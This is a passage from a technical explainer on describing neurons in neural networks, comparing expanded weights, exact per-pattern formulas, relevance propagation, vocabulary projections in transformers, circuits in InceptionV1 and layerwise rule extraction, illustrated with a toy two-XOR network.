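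A description therefore has to be checked on weaker activations as well. This used to be expensive because people had to judge many inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) chose the inputs for its raters by importance sampling, which favors the most informative ones, and combined the raters' answers statistically. These changes reduced the estimated cost of a large study from about $108,000 to $720. The study compared five leading methods for describing neurons in image networks, and Linear Explanations clearly performed best.

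### Multiplying the weight matrices

Another approach describes a second-layer neuron using the weights, without a search. It multiplies the weight picture of each first-layer neuron by the weight connecting that neuron to the second-layer neuron, then adds up the results. The sum has one number per input, so it can also be drawn as a picture.

Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximisation with an early version of this method, which keeps only the strongest connections. They kept 100 first-layer neurons for each second-layer neuron, a number they chose by eye. The method seemed to recover only parts of the features that activation maximisation found. They warned that leaving out the weaker connections could be misleading, and that the method bypasses the nonlinear functions between layers.

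Keeping all the connections gives the matrix product W2W1, called the expanded weights. These have an advantage over W2 itself, because reordering or rescaling the first-layer neurons changes W2 but not the product.

For neuron i, however, almost everything else cancels too:

| Path | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through e | 1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| through f | -1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| through g | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
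| through h | 0 | 0 | -1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the expanded weights, neuron i has no connection to any input. Using different data would not correct this, because the calculation does not use activations. If neuron i received only e and g, its expanded weights would be (1, -1, 1, -1), which correctly describe the one combination it would then detect. The weights cancel because i responds both when a is true and b is false and when b is true and a is false.

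*Visualizing Weights* found the same problem in InceptionV1. The neuron mixed3b 345 detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture. Its inputs include neurons that detect these boundaries in a particular direction, some with the fine texture on one side and some on the other. A neuron two layers back can strongly affect these detectors, exciting some and inhibiting others at the same position. In the expanded weights, the earlier neuron's effects on mixed3b 345 largely cancel, although it does excite or inhibit mixed3b 345 depending on the image.

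Expanded weights work better when the intermediate neurons have similar effects. Another neuron in the same layer, mixed3b 208, combines several neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Their individual weights are hard to summarise, but the expanded weights show that mixed3b 208 detects the absence of colour in the centre of its field of view.

An expanded weight of zero can mean that there is no connection or that several strong connections cancel. Multiplying the absolute values of the weights helps tell these cases apart. For neuron i, this gives (2, 2, 2, 2), so every input has paths to i. But this product does not show when each path is active, and in a fully connected network nearly every input has some path to every neuron.

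*Visualizing Weights* suggests measuring the strongest effect one neuron can have on another, measuring the effect for a particular example, or grouping the effects over many examples. In a ReLU network, the effects for a particular example can be calculated exactly.

### One exact formula per activation pattern

Once we know which first-layer neurons are on, the ReLU functions are no longer an obstacle. Neurons that are on pass their totals through unchanged, and neurons that are off contribute nothing. We can record this in a matrix D, which has a 1 on its diagonal for every neuron that is on and zeros everywhere else. The total entering the second layer is then

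W2D(W1x + b1) + b2

and the effect of each input is given by W2DW1. This differs from the expanded weights only in leaving out the neurons that are off.

For the input (1, -1, 1, -1), neurons e and g are on, so the total entering neuron i is (a - b - 1) + (c - d - 1) - 1, which simplifies to a - b + c - d - 3. For (-1, 1, 1, -1), neurons f and g are on, and the total is -a + b + c - d - 3. The signs of a and b have changed, as they should, because a now has to be false and b true.

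All nine possible first-layer patterns occur among the sixteen inputs, each with its own formula:

| First-layer neurons on | Total entering i | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| e, g | a - b + c - d - 3 | 1 |
| e, h | a - b - c + d - 3 | 1 |
| f, g | -a + b + c - d - 3 | 1 |
| f, h | -a + b - c + d - 3 | 1 |
| e | a - b - 2 | 2 |
| f | -a + b - 2 | 2 |
| g | c - d - 2 | 2 |
| h | -c + d - 2 | 2 |
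| none | -1 | 4 |

Together, these formulas describe neuron i exactly, even for inputs other than +1 and -1. The expanded weights were zero because every formula in which a raises the total has a counterpart in which a lowers it.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) developed this idea into a method called OpenBox in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. They proved that all inputs with the same pattern form a convex region, with flat sides and no dents. An explanation consists of the formula and the conditions that define its region. In the two-XOR network, the first formula in the table applies when a - b and c - d are both greater than 1.

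On 600 test images from each of two clothing datasets, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly. LIME, which fits a simple approximate model around each input, gave predictions that differed from the network's, with large differences for coats and pullovers. Some of the values it gave as probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

The main difficulty is the number of formulas. A network with N ReLU neurons has 2^N conceivable patterns, although far fewer may occur. Chu and colleagues counted the patterns in the training data of three small networks:

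| Task | Hidden neurons | Conceivable patterns | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 |
| Ankle boots or bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 |
| Coats or pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 |

These counts are encouraging, but the networks are tiny. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case, every training example has its own pattern, so the list of formulas is as long as the dataset. Even in the clothing networks, only about half of the test images had the same formula as the image most similar to them.

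A structured task can also produce many patterns. The two-XOR network extended to ten pairs of inputs is still small, but its first layer has 3^10 = 59,049 possible patterns. The network's rule is still simple (every pair must differ), but the list of exact formulas is very long because each way of satisfying or breaking the rule is a separate case.

Chu and colleagues could sometimes shorten the list by requiring non-negative weights during training and encouraging most of them to be zero. The number of patterns for boots and bags fell from 78 to 3, with the same test accuracy of 99.9%, but the number for coats and pullovers fell only from 23 to 18.

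In larger networks, the formulas can also change quickly from one input to the next. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) ran the image network VGG-16 on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The effects of individual pixels on the "barbell" output changed much faster than the output itself. A formula that is exact for one frame may therefore be inaccurate for the next.

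Even when the list is short, the formulas leave out the intermediate steps. The expression a - b + c - d - 3, for example, does not include e or g. To find out that the network computes two XORs, a reader has to compare the formulas or go back to the first hidden layer.

### Dividing one activation among the inputs

Relevance propagation starts with the activation of a neuron on one input and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the activation among the earlier neurons according to how much they contributed, until every share, called relevance, has reached the input layer. For image networks, the result is a heatmap with one number per pixel. Samek and colleagues compare the procedure to the flow of current in an electrical circuit, because the relevance that enters a neuron also leaves it.

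Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived rules for dividing the relevance. Between hidden layers of ReLU neurons, the rule is

R_m = Σ_n (x_m w⁺_mn / Σ_k x_k w⁺_kn) R_n

Here R_n is the relevance of neuron n in the later layer, and x_m is the activation of neuron m in the earlier one. The term w⁺_mn is the weight from m to n, with negative weights replaced by zero. The sum over k covers all neurons in the earlier layer. Each earlier neuron receives a share of R_n in proportion to its positive contribution to n.

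The inputs need a slightly different rule because they can be negative. If they have a fixed range, each input's share depends on its distance from the least favourable value in that range, multiplied by the size of its weight.

The rules come from Taylor expansion, a standard mathematical technique. For each neuron, Montavon and colleagues choose a nearby point where the neuron's relevance is zero. They then credit each input with its distance from that point, multiplied by its effect per unit. They require all biases to be zero or negative so that a suitable point exists, and the two-XOR network meets this condition. In deeper networks, they have to model how a neuron's relevance depends on the earlier activations.

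For the input (1, -1, 1, -1), neuron i has an activation of 1. Neurons e and g contributed equally, so each receives a relevance of 1/2. Neuron e depends on a and b, which are both as far as possible from their least favourable values, so each receives 1/4. The same applies to c and d. The resulting relevances are (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which add up to the activation of 1.

This is a reasonable explanation of the prediction, since changing any one of the four inputs would turn neuron i off. But the shares are the same for all four input combinations that activate i, and they don't show which inputs belong together. We would also get the same shares for the neuron ReLU(a - b + c - d - 3), which detects only one combination. If i is off, there is no relevance to divide, so all the shares are zero. For example, i is off for (1, 1, 1, -1) because a and b are equal, but the shares don't show this.

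Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that it is not enough for the pixels' shares to add up to the neuron's activation. Dividing the activation equally among all pixels, without using the network, would also give shares that are never negative and always add up. Relevance propagation gives exactly this equal division for neuron i. Montavon and colleagues present their method as an explanation of individual predictions, and it should not be taken as a description of a neuron in general.

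Other attribution methods have the same limitation and also depend on choices. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and adds up the effect of each input value along that line. For (1, -1, 1, -1) and a baseline of all zeros, each input again receives 1/4. If the baseline is (-1, -1, -1, -1), meaning everything is false, a and c receive 1/2 each, and b and d receive nothing because their values match the baseline. Both results are correct for their baselines. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many apparent failures of attribution methods to unstated choices of this kind.

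Pixel-flipping tests an attribution by removing pixels, starting with those ranked most relevant, and measuring how quickly the network's output falls. In a comparison by Samek and colleagues, Integrated Gradients caused the fastest initial fall but then levelled off. After they removed 10% of the pixels from a picture of a dog, the network's score for that breed had mostly disappeared, although the picture looked almost intact. Integrated Gradients had found pixels to which the network was very sensitive, but had not identified the whole pattern that the network used.

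*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on 14 networks with hand-set weights. Each network receives a molecule, represented as a graph of atoms and bonds, and detects one specific group of atoms. The networks made no mistakes on millions of molecules, and the researchers knew which atoms each network used. They counted a method as fully successful on a network if it ranked these atoms above all the others in every molecule that contained the group.

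Matuszek and colleagues built each network in two versions, differing only in how the last step combined the results for individual atoms. Both versions classified every molecule correctly. Integrated Gradients was fully successful on 11 of the 14 networks in one version, but on only 1 in the other. So a detail of a network's construction can substantially change an attribution without changing the network's decisions. Two methods designed for this kind of network, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, mostly did no better than chance. The researchers do not claim that the same failures must occur in other types of network.

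It is not clear what a correct attribution would be for a function like the two-XOR. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides hand-built networks for testing attribution methods. Some of these networks compute logical formulas from inputs of +1 and -1. The collection includes correct attributions for a simple AND or OR, but none for logical formulas in general, even though the networks' workings are completely known.

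Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods, such as Integrated Gradients, whose shares always add up to the change in output and which treat sums of functions consistently. They proved that for moderately rich families of models, including neural networks, such methods can fail to improve on random guessing about how a model behaves, though the proof does not show that they always fail. They recommend first deciding what one wants to know, then running the network repeatedly on suitable inputs. Sixteen runs cover every possible input to the two-XOR network, but a digit classifier with 784 pixels has too many possible inputs to try them all, so the result depends on which changes one tests.

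## Can a deep neuron be described by its effect on the output?

We can also describe a neuron by its effect on the network's output, as with the ALVINN neuron whose outgoing weights favoured a left turn. The outgoing weights of neurons in the last hidden layer show this effect directly, but those of earlier neurons connect only to other hidden neurons.

In a network with two hidden layers, multiplying a first-layer neuron's outgoing weights by the output matrix V gives one number for each output. This is the forward version of the expanded weights, and it has the same flaw, because it treats every second-layer neuron as if it were on. In the two-XOR network, the activation of neuron i is the answer, so the calculation gives 1 for each of e, f, g and h. All four neurons can raise the answer, which we couldn't see from the backward product because everything cancelled. But e raises it only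 when c XOR d is true, and the calculation leaves out this condition.

### Turning single neurons on and off

We can find a neuron's effect on the output by running the later layers instead of multiplying weights. Burger and colleagues did this with their denoising networks by setting one first-layer neuron to 1 and the others to 0.

In the two-XOR network, if e is 1 and f, g and h are 0, then i = ReLU(1 - 1) = 0, the same as when all four are off. Turning on only f, g or h gives the same result, so the test suggests that the first hidden layer has no effect on the answer.

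Ablation gives a different result. For the input (1, -1, 1, -1), setting e to 0 lowers i from 1 to 0. The results differ because neuron i is active only when a neuron from each pair is active. The first test removes the partner that e's effect on i depends on, while ablation leaves it in place.

The result of the first test also depends on the value we choose. Setting e to 2 and the others to 0 turns i on, but e never exceeds 1 on the network's real inputs. Testing pairs of neurons would not solve the problem either. Setting any two of the four neurons to 1 gives i = 1, so the result is the same for e and g, which can make the answer true on real inputs, as for e and f, which can never be on together.

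Ablation can also miss a neuron's effects, because the result depends on the inputs tested and because, in larger networks, other neurons may make up for the one removed.

### What residual connections change

In a plain MLP, a first-layer neuron can affect the output only through the nonlinear functions of the second layer. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the neuron's contribution can also reach the output layer directly, as part of that sum.

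Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have this structure. They divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep one list of numbers for each token. Attention layers carry information between the lists of different tokens, and MLP layers process each list separately. Every MLP layer has its own hidden neurons, which read from a token's list and write back to it. An output matrix then converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

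A neuron's outgoing weights therefore have the same length at every depth. In the language model GPT-2 they are 768 numbers, and the output matrix can convert any 768 numbers into scores for its 50,257 tokens. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, set out the calculation. If x is the list before an MLP layer, m_i is the activation of neuron i in that layer, v_i is its list of outgoing weights and E is the output matrix, then

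E(x + Σ_i m_i v_i) = Ex + Σ_i m_i (E v_i)

Each neuron adds a fixed set of vocabulary scores, E v_i, multiplied by its activation. Only the activation changes with the input, so we can sort the vocabulary by a neuron's scores once and read the top words.

In a made-up example with a list of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words, a neuron has the outgoing weights (0.5, 1).

| Word | Row of the output matrix | Score from the neuron |
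|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 2) | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
| coffee | (2, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| car | (1, -1) | 0.5 - 1 = -0.5 |

The neuron promotes hot drinks. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so only the differences between scores matter. If the activation is 1, tea's score rises by 3 relative to car's, which multiplies the ratio of tea's probability to car's by about 20.

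The top words of one GPT-2 neuron include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Graduate students looked for concepts among the top 30 words of each of 120 GPT-2 neurons and matched 37% of the words to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

The calculation covers only a neuron's direct route to the output, so it can miss effects that pass through other neurons. This happens in the version of the two-XOR network with residual connections, where the answer is the number in place i of the shared list. Neuron i writes to that place, so it gets a score of 1. Neuron e writes to place e, which isn't read out as the answer, so it gets a score of 0. But e does affect the answer, because neuron i reads place e before writing its own result.

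### Splitting a neuron into groups of words

Most neurons in language models do not have a coherent list of top words, often because they are polysemantic. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method that looks for several word groups in a single neuron's weights. It does not require any text or running the model.

ROTATE relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. For the scores z that a list of weights gives to the vocabulary, with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

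K(z) = average of ((z - μ)/σ)⁴ - 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If one word in a hundred has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If half the words have a score of 1 and half have 0, the kurtosis is -2.

Avrahamy and colleagues first checked whether neurons with high kurtosis tend to have a clear meaning. They compared neurons that earlier researchers had identified as promoting a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The typical single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in one model and 95% in another. In a third model, kurtosis was close to zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so high kurtosis reflects something the model learned.

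The method then works as follows:

1. It reflects the neuron's weights w to get a new list v, which has the same length as w but a different direction.
2. It adjusts the reflection to minimise -λ log(1 + K(vU)) + 1 - cos(v, w). Here U is the output matrix, and cos(v, w) is 1 if v and w point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The first term favours a few high-scoring words, the second keeps v close to the original weights, and λ sets the balance between them.
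3. It stores v as a "vocabulary channel", hides the words that stood out in it, and starts again.

The researchers repeated this 50 times for each list of weights. Unless the words were hidden, the search kept returning to nearly the same direction.

ROTATE was tested on two language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 random neurons from each of two layers per model. Neurons in these models can have negative activations, which reverse the effect of their outgoing weights. For example, the channels of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma reveal that it promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" when its activation is positive, and "wasn't", "until" and "wait" when its activation is negative.

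To test the channels, the researchers removed one from a neuron's outgoing weights. They then inserted the remaining weights into the model in place of a word and prompted it to describe their content. The removed channel's top words appeared 87–90% less often in its descriptions on average. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made those words appear 14–24% more often on average, though this varied widely.

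This is good evidence that the channels separate different content in the weights, but weaker evidence about what the neuron does in ordinary use. That is because the researchers inserted the weights at the model's first layer, while the neuron writes its output at layer 4, 18 or 22, where fewer layers remain to process it.

Incoming weights read from the same shared list, so ROTATE can split them into words too. For these weights, the researchers had a language model describe each channel, then write 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that did not. A description passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Between 46% and 71% of descriptions passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33–49% for features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find features in a model's activations.

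A simpler method, which repeatedly takes the top 50 words of the original weights and hides them, did much worse, with only 10% of its descriptions passing on 20 Gemma neurons. In another sample of 20 neurons, 97% of the top words in ROTATE's channels were outside the top 200 for the original weights, and their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000. So ROTATE finds words that a direct reading of the weights misses, but the original weights barely favour a typical one of them, so we can't treat a channel's word list as a list of what the whole neuron promotes.

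A single neuron may also be too small a unit. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, looked for groups of neurons that are active together and added up their outgoing weights. They found that the groups for different weekdays share a core of neurons, while other neurons distinguish one day from another. By amplifying groups as a model generated text, they could steer the text towards a concept more effectively than with sparse autoencoder features.

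Such groups might not reveal the steps of the two-XOR network. Neurons e and f together represent a XOR b, but they are never on at the same time, so a search for neurons that are active together gives no basis for combining them.

### Effects that pass through later layers

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) examines CLIP, which converts images and captions into lists of numbers that can be compared with each other. CLIP's image network is a transformer whose residual connections give its MLP neurons a direct route to the output, but the neurons' direct effect on the output is negligible.

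Ablation did not reveal much about individual neurons either, because many neurons encode the same concept and later parts of the network can compensate when one is removed. So the researchers calculated what each neuron contributes to the output through the later attention layers. They call this its second-order effect.

Researchers compared the two approaches by replacing the effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages. The network still classified 52.3% of images correctly when they changed the activations themselves, so that later layers could respond. Accuracy fell to 29.6% when they replaced only the second-order contributions, so that later layers could not compensate.

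The second-order effects were also easier to describe. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and its effect pointed in roughly the same direction each time. The researchers could express this direction as a combination of words. For one neuron, the words included "snowy" and "frost", but also "closings" and "advent". Many neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

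CLIP therefore shows that residual connections alone do not make a neuron's outgoing weights readable. A better description has to include what later layers do with the neuron's output, which can depend on the input. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) does this for transcoder features by adding a term between a feature's output weights and the output matrix. The term measures how changes at the feature's layer carry through to the final list for a particular input. This makes the attribution more reliable, but the resulting list of words is no longer the same for every input. The paper also cautions that words obtained from output weights alone can be noisy.

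### How far from the output can the weights be read?

Avrahamy and colleagues repeated their tests of incoming weights at several depths. The last column of the table shows how often a language model picked the right channel description out of five when given a text that activated the neuron.

| Model | Layer | Descriptions that passed | Texts matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2 | 47% | 41% |
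| Gemma | 4 | 46% | 56% |
| Gemma | 8 | 45% | 44% |
| Gemma | 18 | 46% | 60% |
| Gemma | 24 | 43% | 37% |
| Llama | 4 | 50% | 41% |
| Llama | 8 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama | 18 | 71% | 55% |
| Llama | 22 | 58% | 49% |

A description would pass the first test by chance at most 25% of the time, and the second at most 20%, so the descriptions contain some information at every depth tested. The descriptions do not steadily improve towards the output. In Gemma, the share that passed hardly changes with depth, and the best results in Llama come from layer 18. But these tests concern what activates a neuron, so they don't measure how well its outgoing weights predict its effect.

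In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured something closer to that effect. He trained small language models with 12 layers and converted each MLP layer's output into scores for the vocabulary, then measured the angle between these scores and the model's final scores. An angle of 0° means the two follow the same pattern, and 90° means they are unrelated.

The angle was about 85° through most of the network and fell to about 55° at the end. The last few MLP layers contributed almost all of the final answer's score, and the last one alone contributed about a third. Oskin also applied the output matrix to the shared list after each layer. On average, the final prediction did not reach the top position and stay there until layer 9.2, and for 39% of the tokens this happened only at the last layer. These averages come from five training runs. He excluded four others that did not produce a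 usable model.

An angle near 90° is compatible with the finding by Geva and colleagues that neurons throughout GPT-2 have recognisable top words, 20–65% of which matched a concept, depending on the layer. A neuron can promote drinks even when the model's final prediction is not a drink. Its word list shows what it would add if nothing later intervened, which may not be how the network uses it.

Oskin also found that the directions that represent concepts rotate by about 29° from one layer to the next. The output matrix matches the directions at the end of the network, so it is less suitable for interpreting those in earlier layers. Most of the rotation is the same for all concepts, so it may be possible to correct for it. The tuned lens, an existing method, learns a separate translation for each layer and makes it possible to read intermediate lists that are unreadable with the output matrix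 alone.

In a transformer, the output matrix is a reasonable guide to a neuron's effect only in the last few layers. Oskin's models are small, and where this begins may differ in larger ones. In earlier layers, the words the matrix gives for a neuron can suggest what it is for, but ablation or a similar test is needed to check whether the network uses it that way. In a plain MLP, the earlier layers have no direct route to the output, so a neuron's outgoing weights show its effect on the output only in the last hidden layer.

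## Can meaning be carried upwards one layer at a time?

Describing a neuron by the network's inputs or outputs skips the layers in between. Another strategy is to work upwards from the inputs one layer at a time. We name the neurons in the first hidden layer from their incoming weights, use those names to interpret the weights into the second hidden layer, name the neurons there, and continue in the same way.

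### Naming the neurons of the two-XOR network

We already know that in the first hidden layer of the two-XOR network, e + f means "a differs from b" and g + h means "c differs from d". These meanings let us read neuron i, which has weights of (1, 1, 1, 1) and a bias of -1, as "both pairs differ". If the network had a third hidden layer, we could use this meaning to read the weights from i without going back to a, b, c and d.

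The description stays short as the network grows. With ten pairs of inputs, we need 21 names instead of 59,049 exact formulas. Twenty are for the first-layer neurons, which form ten pairs, and the last, "all ten pairs differ", is for the second-layer neuron.

The weights and bias of i turn it on when the four activations add up to more than 1. This is equivalent to "both pairs differ" only because two neurons from the same pair are never on together and each activation is exactly 1 when the neuron is on. So to interpret the next layer, we need to know not only each neuron's name but also how strongly it activates and which others can be on at the same time.

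We also have to decide which first-layer neurons to group, and this becomes harder in larger networks. A first layer of 64 neurons has 2,016 possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

### Circuits in an image network

The main test of this strategy on a trained network is the work on InceptionV1 from 2020 and 2021. Olah and colleagues call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. They relied largely on feature visualisations to name the features, and *Visualizing Weights* compares these visualisations to variable names in a program.

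InceptionV1 has an advantage over an MLP here because it is a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The connection between two features is therefore a grid of weights, one for each relative position, and we can draw this grid as a picture even deep inside the network. In an MLP, the connection between two hidden neurons is a single number.

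The clearest example is a family of neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. They receive input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. When an early and a late detector respond most strongly to similar angles, the positive weights in the 5 by 5 grid connecting them form a curve, so the late detector responds to short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one. When the two respond most strongly to opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the angle of the late detector.

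Olah and colleagues tested this reading by setting all the weights of a group of curve detectors by hand. The handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. This is better evidence than a plausible picture, because a wrong reading would probably have produced detectors that behaved differently.

For the neuron that detects cars, *Visualizing Weights* shows a separate picture for each position in the grid, representing what the incoming weights there favour together. Windows appear at the top and wheels at the bottom. The method would miss when one position responds to several very different things.

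Sometimes the researchers had to name groups of neurons, as we did with e and f. One example involves six of the neurons that detect texture boundaries in a particular direction. Compressing their incoming weights gives two main components, one that responds to fine texture and one to coarse texture. The six neurons differ mainly in where they detect each kind of texture.

The longest of these circuits spans four layers and detects dog heads. Through three layers, separate neurons respond to dogs facing left and dogs facing right, and the two sets inhibit each other. Later neurons respond to a head facing either way. This last step resembles e + f, since it combines two cases that the network detected separately.

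These examples only partly work upwards, because the researchers used images to name the neurons at both ends of a connection and then checked whether the weights between them made sense. This keeps a mistake in one layer from spreading to the next. But it relies on the visualisations, and Geirhos and colleagues found that visualisations can activate the right neuron through the wrong earlier neurons.

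The circuits are also incomplete. The curve detectors have many smaller incoming weights whose role Olah and colleagues do not understand. Parts of a dog's head can also influence the later head detectors without passing through the left-facing and right-facing neurons. The researchers often studied circuits of fewer than a dozen features, so understanding a circuit does not mean understanding the whole layer.

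Polysemantic neurons were a more serious obstacle. InceptionV1 contains narrow bottleneck layers that squeeze many features into few neurons. *Visualizing Weights* reports that these layers are often polysemantic and that it can be more helpful to skip them by using expanded weights. Even the curve detector grids are expanded weights, which ignore one ReLU. So the researchers skipped some of the layers whose neurons were hardest to name. Superposition also makes the car circuit hard to follow past the car neuron.

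### Extracting rules from each layer

Rule extraction replaces a network with a list of IF-THEN rules. Most early methods that looked inside the network could handle only one hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended one of them to any number of layers. It uses decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each path through a tree gives one rule.

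1. DeepRED runs the training examples through the network and records every activation.
2. It fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. This gives rules such as "IF h2 > 0.5 AND h1 ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1", where h1 and h2 are activations.
3. It takes each condition, such as h2 > 0.5, and fits a new tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. It repeats this step until it reaches the inputs.
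4. It merges the rules by replacing each condition with the rules that describe it, one layer at a time. Along the way it deletes impossible rules and redundant conditions.

For the two-XOR network, the ideal rules for i would be "e and g", "e and h", "f and g" and "f and h". Replacing e with "a is true and b is false", and the others likewise, gives four rules with four conditions each, one for each input that activates i. The rules are correct, but they no longer show the two XORs. With ten pairs of inputs, the same procedure would give 1,024 rules with 20 conditions each.

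The list grows because merging multiplies alternatives. If a rule has two conditions, and there are N1 ways to satisfy one and N2 ways to satisfy the other, merging turns it into N1 × N2 rules. The new rules are also longer, so the next merge has more conditions to replace.

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on a hand-built network with eight inputs and five hidden layers that computes parity, meaning whether an odd number of inputs are true. Suppose that such a network combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Each XOR has two rules with two conditions, so the merged rules grow as follows:

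| Inputs covered | Rules | Conditions per rule | Total conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 × 2² = 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 8 | 8 × 2⁴ = 128 | 8 | 1,024 |

The most accurate rules that DeepRED extracted had 1,024 conditions. Before merging, the same computation is only seven XORs of two values each. The layers therefore have a short description, and the rules are long because they are written in terms of the inputs.

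The experiment also shows that the hidden layers contain useful information. DeepRED matched the parity network perfectly using 150 of the 256 possible inputs. A decision tree fitted directly to the network's answers, without using its hidden layers, did no better than chance. In the best case, DeepRED needs only a few examples, as long as they cover every combination within each pair.

DeepRED often failed to finish on trained networks. Of 141 runs on five networks, including the parity network, 65 (46%) stopped early, mostly because merging used too much memory. For a network that recognised the digit 1, with hidden layers of only 10 and 5 neurons, 4 of 21 runs succeeded, and all four first discarded the less important pixels.

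*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE finds rules that predict the network's output. It then treats all the conditions of a rule as one yes-or-no question and fits a tree that predicts the answer directly from the inputs. If two rules lead to N1 and N2 alternatives, the result has N1 + N2 rules.

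The following table compares ECLAIRE with an updated version of DeepRED. Fidelity is the share of test examples on which the rules give the same answer as the network.

| Task | Hidden layers | DeepRED rules | DeepRED fidelity | ECLAIRE rules | ECLAIRE fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of 2 inputs out of 10 | 3 | 9,150 | 88% | 87 | 91% |
| Breast cancer type | 2 | 4,141 | 92% | 48 | 95% |
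| Gamma ray detection | 3 | 5,143 | 81% | 396 | 87% |
| Neutrino detection | 5 | 263 | 86% | 1,485 | 95% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 2 | 16,203 | 4% | 1,219 | 56% |

These are averages over five runs, and DeepRED's rule counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 16,000 rules on the XOR task. DeepRED's list for neutrinos is short only because the researchers had to prune it heavily to finish within six hours.

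In the XOR task, eight of the ten inputs are irrelevant. ECLAIRE's rules rarely included them, but a significant fraction of DeepRED's did. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had expected ECLAIRE to do better because it does not stack one approximation on top of another.

ECLAIRE achieves this by leaving out the links between hidden layers. Its final rules connect inputs to answers and do not describe a second-layer neuron in terms of the first layer. High fidelity also does not show that the rules follow the network's steps. Trees fitted only to the network's answers came within two percentage points of ECLAIRE on the breast cancer, gamma ray and neutrino tasks, and did better than ECLAIRE on letters, with a fidelity of 60%. On the XOR task, however, these trees were no better than chance.

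Another method keeps the layers separate. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method*, Wang, Wang and Tang (2020) fitted a tree to every neuron and linked the trees in the same order as the network's layers. To do this, they rounded each activation to on or off. If the same pattern in one layer led to different results in the next, they kept the most common result.

With two hidden layers, the linked trees agreed with a digit classifier on 90% of test images. With three hidden layers, they agreed with a classifier of small colour photographs on only 31%. Depth may not explain the drop, because the second task is much harder and the network itself was right only 49% of the time. The rules for a single image also became more complicated with every layer. Rounding loses no information in the two-XOR network, where first-layer activations are always 0 or 1, but in other networks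 it discards the activation strengths that the next layer uses.

González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, retrain the network to make its rules easier to extract. The rules then describe the retrained network, which may not work the same way as the original.

### Networks that compute known functions

If researchers choose the function that a network learns, they can compare the names they find with the right answer. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* does this for logical formulas. In one example, a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons learned a formula that is true if both inputs in at least one of eight pairs are true.

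Inputs 3 and 11, one of these pairs, both have positive weights to the same six hidden neurons (0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15). Each of the six exceeds its threshold when both inputs are true. Neuron 4 also responds to three other pairs, so describing it alone would mean listing four unrelated pairs. The six neurons as a set have a single meaning, "3 and 11 are both true".

Inputs from different pairs share fewer neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 share only neurons 0 and 4, so the signal is weaker when both are true. Neuron 3 also turns on and lowers the output, which helps prevent a wrong answer.

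The paper recovers the pairs from the weights without running the network. For each input, it lists the weights to all the hidden neurons, ignores their signs, and finds the other input with the most similar list. When the network had enough training data to learn its formula well, this procedure identified nearly all the pairs.

We can try the same procedure on the first layer of the two-XOR network. Ignoring signs, the weights to e, f, g and h are:

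- a and b: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- c and d: (0, 0, 1, 1)

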